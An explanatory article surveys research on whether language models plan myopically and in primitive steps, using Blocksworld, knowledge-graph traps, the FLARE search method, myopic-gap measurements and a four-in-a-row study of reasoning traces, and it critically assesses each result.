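# Short-horizon, low-level planning in language models as a form of shortcut learning

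## What do planning, horizon and shortcut mean?

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a state that satisfies a goal. For decades, researchers mainly used classical planners, which are programs that search a formal description of a problem for such a sequence. Researchers now also give planning problems to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies build these models into agents that click through websites, edit software or do other tasks on a computer, one action at a time.

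Several studies report that language models choose actions based on the next step or two and hardly at all on where the plan leads. Some researchers suspect that the models have learned a shortcut, a rule that works on familiar problems and fails on others. Other studies find that the strongest models can write valid plans of several hundred steps. These findings can both be true, because writing a long plan does not require looking far ahead.

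### Planning problems and Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses the standard definition of a classical planning problem, which consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain specifies which facts can be true or false and which actions exist. A state assigns true or false to each of those facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can occur, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) and the facts it makes false (delete effects).

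If we write a state *s* as the set of facts true in it, then carrying out action *a* gives the new state

*s′* = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. When all actions have the same cost, an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions. Nothing in this setting is random or hidden, so a program can check any proposed plan by stepping through it.

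The standard language for describing such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A PDDL problem consists of a domain file and a task file. In a delivery example from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the domain file specifies that trucks can be in cities and that driving moves a truck between connected cities. The task file specifies that a particular truck is in Paris with a package for London.

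Blocksworld is the domain that researchers use most often to explain planning, and many of the tests on language models use it too. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and a hand can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. The PDDL version in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) needs only five kinds of fact (one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear, the hand is holding a block, the hand is empty) and four actions:

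- **Pick up** a block from the table. The block must be clear and the hand empty.
- **Put down** the block in the hand. It is then on the table and clear, and the hand is empty.
- **Stack** the block in the hand on another block, which must be clear and no longer is afterwards.
- **Unstack** a block from the block beneath it. The upper block must be clear and the hand empty. The lower block becomes clear.

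### A worked example

Take three blocks. C sits on A, A is on the table, and B is on the table by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. In PDDL notation the starting state is

`(on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B) (clear C) (clear B) (handempty)`

and the goal is `(and (on A B) (on B C))`. The goal has two parts, and B and C are both clear at the outset, so one part is within easy reach: two actions put B on C. Unfortunately A is then at the bottom of a pile of three, and the planner has to take the pile apart again.

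| Step | Best plan | Goal parts satisfied | B on C first | Goal parts satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | 0 | Pick up B | 0 |
| 2 | Put down C | 0 | Stack B on C | 1 |
| 3 | Pick up B | 0 | Unstack B from C | 0 |
| 4 | Stack B on C | 1 | Put down B | 0 |
| 5 | Pick up A | 1 | Unstack C from A | 0 |
| 6 | Stack A on B | 2 | Put down C | 0 |
| 7 | | | Pick up B | 0 |
| 8 | | | Stack B on C | 1 |
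| 9 | | | Pick up A | 1 |
| 10 | | | Stack A on B | 2 |

Starting with the other part of the goal also takes ten actions. The planner uses four to clear A and stack it on B, but B is then stuck under A, and finishing takes six more.

The problem comes from computer scientist Gerald Sussman's doctoral research, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). It presented HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures for known types of problem and wrote a new one when none applied. Many planners of the period split a goal into parts and completed one part before starting the next. On this problem, that method misses the best plan whichever part it completes first, because the best plan must begin with an action that satisfies neither part.

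### Length, depth and level

Plan length is the number of actions in a plan. The two plans in the table have six and ten actions, and the shorter one shows more foresight. Even so, people often take plan length as a measure of foresight, perhaps because it is easy to count.

Lookahead depth, or horizon, is the number of future steps whose consequences affect the choice of the present action. The starting state allows only two actions, picking up B and unstacking C. Suppose a planner scores each by the largest number of goal parts it can satisfy within *k* actions, counting that one:

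- With *k* = 1, both score zero.
- With *k* = 2 or 3, picking up B scores one and unstacking C scores zero, so the planner picks up B.
- With *k* = 4 or 5, both score one.
- With *k* = 6, unstacking C scores two and picking up B still scores one.

So this planner must look six actions ahead before its scores favor the right start. At *k* = 2 it does worse than the ten-action plan. After it puts B on C, its only legal action is to lift B off again, and then the best score comes from putting B straight back, so it never reaches the goal. A planner is myopic if it decides only by near consequences, even when more distant ones are available. The extreme case is a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score.

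A model plans deeply only if it passes the values of the future states it generates back to its first choice, a step called value backup. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on the distinction between generating states and backing up their values in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, a study of models playing a board game. They measure depth as the greatest number of moves a model looks ahead in its written reasoning, and breadth as the number of first moves it considers. They then examine separately whether the deep part of the search influences the move. In their sense, a myopic player may write out a long line of play and still choose its move based on the position one move ahead.

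The number six in the example also depends on the scoring rule. A planner with a better rule can find the same plan with no lookahead. For example, it can put every block on the table and then build the goal tower from the bottom up. For the three blocks, this produces the best plan listed in the table. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this strategy in Blocksworld, although it could have kept parts of the existing towers. Reversing a tower of 100 blocks this way takes 396 actions, each of them obvious from the current state and the goal. Moving every block directly to its final place takes 200. The planner that considers less therefore writes the longer plan, and an observer who sees only a correct plan of 396 steps learns very little about how far ahead the planner looked.

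*PlanBench* contains a small example of the same kind. A yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough, but OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a plan with six because it also moved the red block from the blue one to the table before stacking the orange block on it. The plan is valid, and the benchmark scored it as a success. It fits the rule of taking everything down first, though a single plan can fit many rules.

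The level of a plan's steps is a separate property. A low-level step is a single primitive action, such as lifting one block or clicking one button. A subgoal is an intermediate state that the planner aims to reach through several such steps. The six-action plan divides into three subgoals of two actions each: C on the table, B on C, and A on B. A planner that uses these subgoals covers all six actions by ordering only three items.

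Short-sighted planning and low-level planning can occur separately. A planner of the early 1970s that completes the subgoal "B on C" before considering "A on B" is working in subgoals, but it is still short-sighted, because it must undo the first subgoal to achieve the second. A low-level planner, in turn, can look all the way to the goal. Three blocks allow just 22 states (13 with an empty hand and 9 with a block in it), so a program can try every sequence of primitive actions, shortest first, and find the six-action plan without forming a subgoal. How far ahead a model looks and how large its steps are therefore require separate evidence.

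### How a language model writes a plan

A classical planner can search for any length of time before it outputs anything, whereas a language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In each step, called a forward pass, the network passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software then selects a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. An action such as "unstack C from A" is several tokens long, so producing it takes several forward passes.

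Under this procedure, the model can start writing a plan without having decided the rest of it. In the three-block problem, the first word can already rule out the best plan. If it is "unstack", the best plan is still available. If it is "pick", the only legal continuation is to pick up B, and the shortest valid plan from there has eight actions, because the hand has to put B down again. The model cannot delete what it has written, but it can add actions to correct a mistake.

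Any foresight must therefore happen in one of two places. The first is inside the network, in the activations (the numbers passed between layers) that produce each token. This is called latent planning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), concludes that the number of layers strictly limits how many successive steps a model can work through this way. A network of fixed depth cannot solve problems whose chain of necessary steps grows with the size of the input, and some tasks require a minimum number of layers.

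The other place is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which can run to thousands of tokens in current reasoning models. Each written step becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the text works as an external memory and the computation can continue well beyond one pass through the layers. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier tokens) that pick up the latest intermediate result and carry it forward. A model can try "pick up B", write out the consequences, and abandon the idea before it begins the plan. This makes deep lookahead possible, but only an experiment can show whether the final choice uses it.

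### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder test conditions. The term comes from work on image recognition and does not refer to short plans. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout, but it drops to random guessing when the experimenters move the shapes to other positions, because it has learned location instead of shape.

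At least three rules solve the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Only a test on systematically different data, called an out-of-distribution test, can tell these rules apart. The definition also separates shortcuts from overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails even on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on those new examples, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. A rule is a shortcut only relative to an intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations.

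*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to text, mostly for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which are small by present standards. Its main example is a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Models tend to answer "contradiction" whenever a word such as "never" or "no" appears. For example, "The shop is never open on Sunday evenings" follows from "The shop closes at noon on Sundays", but the word "never" pushes such a model towards answering "contradiction". Models learn this rule because negation words and contradictions often occur together in the training data.

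Making models larger has not clearly stopped them from relying on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, cites numerous studies in which scale did not help and several in which larger models exploited shortcuts more.

Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to head jerks and other unconscious cues from the people around him. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

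The basic test for a shortcut is still to remove the cue. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) bases its working definition on this test for models that write out their reasoning. A piece of reasoning counts as a shortcut if its answer passes while a hint or a loophole in the grading is present and fails once it is removed. Pan and colleagues instead define shortcuts as correlations or surface rules that imitate reasoning without doing the underlying computation. In Blocksworld, the rule of taking every block down first skips the search that a planner might do but always produces a valid plan. This rule might count as a shortcut under Pan and colleagues' definition, but under Geirhos and colleagues' definition it does not count until someone finds conditions that break it.

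### The thesis

The thesis examined here is that language models choose actions by their near-term consequences and work in low-level steps, and that they do both because training has taught them a shortcut instead of planning.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the claim about horizon most directly. It argues that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy, in which the model always takes the action with the best local score, such as the most plausible next step. Early actions therefore cannot reflect consequences that arrive late. On this account, the policy is adequate for short problems but fails on long ones. The argument is about how far ahead models plan, so the claims that they plan in low-level steps and that this planning is a shortcut need separate evidence. A short horizon may or may not meet the criteria for a shortcut.

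Chen and colleagues describe a wider dispute over whether language models can plan. Some researchers hold that they cannot plan at all, because writing one token after another does not support systematic search and backtracking. Others point to reasoning models' results in competitive programming, mathematics and strategic games, which all seem to require planning over many steps. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems modelled on the 2023 planning competition, while the best of three leading classical planners solved 234.

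## What goes wrong when each step is chosen on its own?

A planner can reach a dead end even though every one of its steps looked sensible when it took it. Wang and colleagues argue that this regularly happens to language models that reason step by step, and they write the selection rule as a formula. In state *s*, an agent can take any action *a* from a set *A*(*s*). The transition function *T*(*s*, *a*) gives the state that follows, and *r̂* is a score for the move, such as how plausible the model finds it. The greedy policy π takes the action with the highest score:

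π(*s*) = arg max *r̂*(*s*, *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*)), over all *a* in *A*(*s*).

The formula has no term for anything after the next state. To find the best whole sequence of *H* actions, a planner would have to maximize the sum of the scores along it:

*R* = Σ *r̂*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), for *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

### A trap for the greedy rule

Suppose an agent has two first actions, A and B, and scores them 0.7 and 0.3. Neither earns a reward by itself. After A, the only available action ends the task with a reward of 0. After B, the only available action reaches the goal for a reward of 10.

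The greedy agent takes A because 0.7 is more than 0.3, and it gets no reward. An agent that adds up the rewards over two steps gets 0 + 0 for A and 0 + 10 for B, so it takes B. If the goal were worth 1,000, the greedy agent would still take A, so its loss has no upper limit.

One possible fix is to keep several partial sequences at once, as beam search does. At each step, it extends all of them and keeps those with the highest total scores, up to a fixed number called the beam width. With a width of two, the agent keeps both A and B. If the step from B to the goal then scores 1.0 and the step after A scores 0, the totals are 1.3 for the path through B and 0.7 for the path through A, so beam search finds the goal.

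With two more dead ends, scored 0.6 and 0.5, the beam keeps the actions scored 0.7 and 0.6 and drops B, so the score of 1.0 never enters the comparison. A width of four would keep B here, but with one more dead end scored above 0.3, the beam would drop it again.

### Three worst-case results

Wang and colleagues generalize these examples in three propositions. The first is that for any score that prefers one action to another in some state, there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns nothing while the best policy earns an arbitrarily large reward. The second is that for any beam width, some combination of environment and score makes beam search discard the only optimal path at the first step. Its proof uses one more decoy than the beam can hold. The third, on lookahead, is that in some environments an agent that goes by the score alone earns nothing, while an agent that simulates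 one step further earns the maximum.

The proofs are correct but cover only the worst case. The proof about greedy choice starts with a score and then constructs an environment in which that score is wrong, so it does not apply to a score that tracks long-run value. If each action's score equaled the largest total reward still obtainable after taking it, A would score 0 and B would score 10, and the greedy policy would be optimal. Wang and colleagues state that they assume no such link between score and future reward. The Blocksworld rule of taking every block down first is a milder case of the same thing.

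The same kind of construction also defeats lookahead. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues place every reward just beyond the range of a planner that looks *k* steps ahead, and they break ties in favor of the wrong action. Over *H* steps, with *R*max as the largest single reward, the planner then loses at least

*R*max × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 13 steps, a planner that looks two steps ahead can miss four such rewards, and one that looks five steps ahead can miss two. A longer horizon reduces the possible loss, but only a horizon that covers the delay removes it.

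In the theory, the lookahead agent wins partly because it has better information. It has the true transition function and the true rewards, while the greedy agent uses a score for the state and the action that need not reflect the next state at all. The experiments use the formula at the start of this section, which already includes the next state. An agent that applied that formula to the two-action trap, with the true rewards as its score, would find a reward of 0 for both A and B and might choose either.

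In the proof about lookahead, "one-step lookahead" means adding the reward for the present action to the reward for the next one. The appendix on longer horizons counts only the present reward when *k* = 1, which makes it the greedy rule, so the proof's one-step lookahead corresponds to *k* = 2 in the appendix.

### Traps in knowledge graphs

Wang and colleagues use knowledge graphs to test whether real scores mislead models this badly. A knowledge graph is a network of entities (such as people, films and countries) joined by named relations. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent might start at the film, follow the "director" link to a person, and then follow another link to a place. Following a link is one action, usually called a hop.

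They use three sets of questions. Most WebQSP questions need one or two hops and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) typically needs two to four, while GrailQA asks for more complex combinations of relations. Each question comes with a part of the graph that is sure to contain a path to the answer, so the agent cannot fail because information is missing. The default model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The main comparison keeps the model, the agent software and the score the same and changes only the way the agent selects actions:

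- Single step applies the greedy formula.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores.
- Lookahead tries each possible action, follows it for two steps in all, and picks the action with the best total. It chooses the second step greedily.

The researchers also use the graph and the scores to look for traps at the first step of each question, without running any agent. A first action is a trap if it is among the highest-scoring ones but leads somewhere much worse than an alternative does, such as a place from which the agent can no longer reach the answer. At least one other first action must still lead to a correct answer.

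The table gives the results, with accuracy figures for Llama 3.1 8B in the Think-on-Graph agent framework. FLARE is the remedy Wang and colleagues propose.

| Strategy | Takes a trap at step 1 | Average step of first error | Recovers after first error | Accuracy, CWQ | Accuracy, WebQSP | Accuracy, GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 46.9% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
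| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 51.3% | 77.1% | 75.4% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 52.7% | 77.9% | 74.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 58.1% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Beam search falls into more traps than the single-step rule, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its reliance on accumulated local scores, but it still answers more questions correctly. Lookahead falls into only a third as many traps as beam search, but its accuracy in this framework is about the same, and slightly lower on GrailQA. In a second framework, Plan-on-Graph, lookahead has a clearer advantage, scoring 83.9% on GrailQA against 75.9% for beam search with the same model.

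The trap rates cannot apply to all the questions. On GrailQA, the single-step agent takes a trap 58.7% of the time and recovers from 4.8% of its first errors. If those rates held for every question, its accuracy could be at most about 44%, but the table shows 71.7%. The trap figures most likely cover only questions where a trap exists, so they show what happens at a misleading first step but not how often such steps occur.

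The trap rates are also somewhat circular. A trap by definition has a high score, and the single-step rule picks the action with the highest score, so the rule's trap rate mainly measures how often the highest-scoring action is a bad one.

Wang and colleagues also intervene directly by forcing the first action. When that action is correct, the strategies perform equally well, and when it is a trap, they all fail. This is good evidence that the difference between the strategies lies in the first choice, though the paper reports these results in words, without figures. However, some traps cut off the answer, so no strategy could recover from them. The tasks are also short. A two-step lookahead covers most WebQSP questions entirely, so it is hard to say from these data how a slightly longer view would help in a plan of fifty actions.

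### FLARE

FLARE, short for Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation, combines three things that Wang and colleagues consider necessary for planning: simulating the future, backing up its value to earlier actions, and committing to only one action at a time. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which builds up a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation. For each decision, it works as follows:

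1. A language model proposes up to eight actions in the current state.
2. The program simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three steps deep. To decide which branch to follow, it uses the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) + 1.4 × √(log *N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)). Here *Q* is the average result so far, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has tried that action there. The second term is large for actions it has rarely tried, so it does not settle on an early favorite too soon.
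3. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with others. If the path closely resembles one in memory, the program reuses the old score.
4. The program passes the score back to every action on the path and updates the averages. This is the value backup.
5. The agent carries out the first action with the highest average, and then starts again from the new state.

Across four models and two agent frameworks, average accuracy rises from 59.8% with the single-step rule to 71.8% with FLARE on CWQ, from 78.2% to 89.9% on WebQSP, and from 76.5% to 87.8% on GrailQA. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beats the much stronger GPT-4o with the single-step rule in five of six comparisons and trails by 0.1 points in the sixth.

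These gains may come partly from better evaluation of paths, not just from lookahead. The single-step, beam and lookahead agents add up scores for individual steps, whereas FLARE uses a model to compare whole paths. FLARE also uses more tokens, about 21,000 on average, and without the limit on candidate actions it needs about 61,000 to reach the same accuracy.

The researchers sorted by hand 50 failures for each method and dataset. With single-step choice and beam search, most failures came from an early action that looked good but ruined the rest of the path. With FLARE, looping and stopping too early made up a larger share of the failures.

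Another test uses ALFWorld, a household simulation in which an agent types commands to find, move and use objects. With the model GPT-4o mini, an agent using ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions, completed 61.3% of tasks. Adding beam search raised this to 66.7%, and adding FLARE raised it to 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at the task, reached 77.4% when it reasoned before acting. Wang and colleagues credit this agent with partial lookahead and partial value backup. This suggests that training can supply much of the foresight that FLARE gets from a separate search program, which weakens the claim that models need such a program to plan well.

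The larger limitation is that the single-step agent is greedy by design, because the experimenters' software takes the highest-scoring action at every state. The experiments show that greedy choices hurt performance when the score is misleading, but they do not show that every reasoning model is greedy. Chen and colleagues' study of four-in-a-row examines the separate question of whether models weigh A against B in their written reasoning before they commit.

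### The myopic gap

An earlier study looked for greed in a model's ordinary output. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, compare the answer a model writes when it always takes the most probable continuation with the most probable complete answer it could have written. The difference is the myopic gap:

*p*\* = max *P*(*a*₀, …, *a*_T) − *P*(*a*′₀, …, *a*′_T),

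where the second sequence is the one the model writes step by step.

For example, suppose a model gives the opening step X a probability of 0.6 and Y a probability of 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after X and 0.9 after Y. If the model chooses the most likely step each time, it starts with X and produces an answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Starting with Y would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the gap is 0.18. In the study, any gap above 0.01 counts as myopic.

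Nobody can check every possible answer, so Ma and colleagues use the best answers found by beam search and by their own method. Both methods may miss a better answer, so the counts are minimum estimates. They tested Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| | Wrong answers that were myopic | Correct answers that were myopic | All answers that were myopic |
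|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 290 of 379 (77%) | 539 of 940 (57%) | 829 of 1,319 (63%) |
| MATH | 2,172 of 3,513 (62%) | 785 of 1,487 (53%) | 2,957 of 5,000 (59%) |

Wrong answers were more often myopic, but so were more than half of the correct ones, so the gap is only a weak sign of error. The gap also measures something different from Wang and colleagues' traps. In the example, the probability of 0.6 for X sums over all the answers that begin with X, so the model's choice depends on what could follow. The model may be making a mistake when it chooses an opening with many moderately likely continuations over one with a single very likely continuation, but the most probable answer may also be incorrect.

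A second test suggests why early errors go unnoticed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the progress of an agent in ALFWorld, its ratings correlated only weakly with those of human judges (0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation rose to 0.29 when the model could also read three further steps. On GSM8K, Llama 3 gave the first wrong step in a solution about the same score as a correct one, and the difference became clear only a few steps later. Reading three further steps did not consistently help there. The model's calibration improved slightly, but its correlation with the human labels fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

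Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called predictive decoding. Before committing to each step, the model samples several continuations a few steps long. The program gives more weight to continuations to which the model assigns higher probability, draws one at random according to these weights, keeps only its first step, and repeats the procedure. The method needs no further training.

With Llama 3 8B, looking ahead with predictive decoding raised accuracy from 71.3% to 78.5% on GSM8K and from 29.7% to 34.0% on MATH. A wider beam search, which here ranked answers by the model's own probabilities, did about as well (78.4% and 34.4%) but used roughly three times the computation.

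On GSM8K, a single step of foresight produced most of the gain, reaching 77.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, one step gave 45.1%, barely above the 44.3% of ordinary generation, and six steps gave 57.3%. The HumanEval result is better evidence that looking further ahead helps, because sampling several candidates with only one step of foresight barely improved the score.

Predictive decoding helped agents more on some tasks than on others. Llama 3.1 70B completed 44.0% of ALFWorld tasks with predictive decoding and 19.4% when it produced one action after another. On formal planning problems written in PDDL, the success rate rose only from 35.0% to 38.3%, using about fifty times as much computation. The difference may be because a likely-sounding future is a better guide in household tasks, where the model's training text describes what usually happens next, than in puzzles,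 where one illegal action spoils the plan.

### False first steps

Both studies attribute the problem to how a model or its software selects steps. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue instead that a model has a plan for the whole response at every moment, and that the plan changes as the model reads its own output. An observer who compares an early plan with later text would then find a poor match and conclude that the model had looked only a few words ahead.

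The argument starts from training. To predict the next token *x* after a prompt *I*, a model should in principle consider every complete response *s* that might follow:

*P*(*x* | *I*) = ∫ *P*(*x* | *s*) *P*(*s* | *I*) d*s*.

In words, the probability of the next token is an average over possible responses, weighted by how likely each response is. Yan and colleagues then describe the choice of response as Bayesian inference, which combines what the model expected beforehand with the evidence in the prompt:

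*P*(*s* | *I*, φ) ∝ *P*(*I* | *s*, φ) × *P*(*s* | φ),

where φ is the general kind of task. The last factor, called the prior, is what the model expects of any response to such a task. The factor before it measures how well a response fits this particular prompt.

People write prompts, and human text differs slightly from the text that models produce. According to Yan and colleagues, this makes a model less certain what a prompt requires, so it relies heavily on its prior at first. As its own output accumulates, the context becomes more familiar, the model gives the evidence more weight, and its plan moves toward what the prompt requires. If so, a model's early output should be more biased than its later output, and its plans should become steadier as it writes.

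The first experiment tests the prediction about steadiness. Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. Each model did this 69 times with different starting heights between 151 and 220 centimeters, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers then used a regression to predict later guesses from the model's earlier activations.

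The activations predicted the next guesses fairly well and distant ones poorly, as expected of a short-sighted planner. But predictions at a fixed distance improved as the sequence grew. For the third guess ahead, the share of variation the regression explained rose to nearly 80% for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

A plan is only one possible reason for this. When a model always takes the most probable token, its starting number determines the whole sequence, and such sequences easily settle into a pattern. The next numbers are then predictable from the earlier ones, whether or not the model has planned them. The regression also used thousands of activation values but only 69 sequences, and Yan and colleagues do not report testing it on sequences it was not fitted to.

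The second experiment has a right answer to compare with. The researchers drew 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, with its mean set to one of seven values from −50 to 50, and asked each model to continue the series. They then started over, replacing the original numbers with the model's own 64, and asked it to continue those. They did this 100 times for each mean.

The models' numbers tended to start too low and then move toward the true mean, sometimes overshooting it. When the true mean was 10, for example, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original series and 9.4 after its own series. When the true mean was 50, the averages were 43.7 and 49.2.

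That fits the prediction, but the rest of the data fit it less well. With means of 30 and −30, Llama's first number was further from the truth after its own series than after the original one. Qwen's first numbers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of series at any of the seven means. The early bias is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that a model's own text removes it depends mostly on three of Llama's seven conditions.

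Neither task involves a goal or actions that rule out later ones, and Yan and colleagues leave open whether free text behaves the same way. A model can guess one height badly and still guess the next one well, but an agent that has taken action A in the trap cannot go back, even if its plan has since improved. If Yan and colleagues are right, the first action is especially risky, because the model chooses it when it has written the least. This would also produce early errors like those Wang and colleagues found, but it can be tested differently. Rewriting a human prompt in the model's own words should improve the first choice if unfamiliar text is the problem, and should make little difference if the model is following a misleading score.

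## How far ahead does written reasoning look, and does the choice depend on it?

A model that reasons in writing can compare where its possible actions lead before it chooses one. To test whether models do this, Chen and colleagues had them play four-in-a-row, extracted the search from their written reasoning, and checked which parts of that search predicted their moves.

### The tournament

Chen and colleagues used a version of four-in-a-row in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to line up four pieces horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. They chose this game over chess and Go because those are so common in training text that a model might play them partly from memory.

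Each of 27 models played four games against every other model, 1,404 games in all. The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning from 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they analyzed the other 14, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Those 14 wrote 9,696 readable traces in 1,092 games.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the model considered for itself, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, the third contains the model's answers to those replies, and so on. Each level is one ply, or one move by one player. GPT-5 had instructions to include only moves that the model explicitly considered in the trace.

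To check the extraction, a person built trees by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's tree was identical to the hand-built one in 75% of cases, and the typical mismatch was a single move. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of traces. GPT-5 missed more moves at deeper levels, but it also added wrong ones there at a similar rate, so it did not consistently make the trees look shallower.

The trees made by hand are mostly flat. Of their 1,150 moves, 800 are first moves, 186 are replies by the opponent, and 164 are deeper. So the models wrote down no reply to at least three quarters of the first moves they considered.

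### Depth, breadth and winning

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more games at the higher of two reasoning settings. The network was the same at both, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement.

The improvement does not seem to come from looking further ahead. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. Chen and colleagues used a regression to predict each model's winning rate from its depth and its breadth, the number of first moves it considered. Breadth had a clear positive effect (coefficient 0.075, *p* = 0.0025), while depth had no detectable effect (−0.015, *p* = 0.82).

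This regression covers only 14 models, and the models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate. No model averaged even four plies, so the data cannot show how much a six-ply search would help. The opponents were also language models, and spotting immediate threats may be enough to beat players who often overlook the next reply.

### Four rules for choosing a move

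To test whether the deeper parts of a tree affect the choice, Chen and colleagues compared four rules that take a search tree and predict the move. All four use the same formula to score a board position *s*:

*h*(*s*) = *w*₀(φ₀(*s*, self) − φ₀(*s*, opponent)) + Σ *w*ᵢ(*C* φᵢ(*s*, self) − φᵢ(*s*, opponent)).

Here φ₀ measures how close a player's pieces are to the center. The other four φᵢ count patterns such as three pieces in a row with the fourth square open. The weights *w* set how much each feature counts, and *C* is above 1 when a player favors attack over defense. The researchers fitted *w* and *C* separately for each language model and each rule.

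The rules differ in how they turn position scores into a value *V* for each first move:

- The full-tree rule scores only the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes those scores back. Where the model is to move, *V*(*s*) is the maximum of the values one ply further on. Where the opponent is to move, it is the minimum, because the opponent will pick what is worst for the model. This is called minimax.
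- The myopic rule scores the position directly after each first move, so *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*), and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount rule mixes the two. Where the opponent is to move, *V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ min *V*(*s*′), where *s*′ is a position one ply further on. Where the model is to move, the minimum becomes a maximum. With γ = 0 this is the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree rule.
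- The no-tree rule ignores the written reasoning and scores every legal move by the position directly after it.

Each rule then assigns every move a probability proportional to *e* raised to that move's value, so the highest-valued move is the most likely to be chosen but isn't certain to be.

Suppose a model considers two first moves, P and Q, and two replies to each. P looks strong, but one reply to it gives the opponent a serious threat.

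| First move | Score right after it | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | −6 | 5 | −6 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The myopic rule gives P a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives it less than 0.1%. Playing P would therefore be strong evidence for the myopic rule if the model's own text contains the dangerous reply. Under the discount rule, P is worth 5 − 11γ and Q is worth 3 − 2γ, so Q is the better move when γ exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22.

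### The myopic rule fits best

The comparison covers 13 models and excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which produced too few usable trees. The myopic rule fitted every model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. On 1,236 turns only the myopic rule predicted the actual move, and on 512 turns only the full-tree rule did. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. The full-tree rule also did worse the deeper a model had searched.

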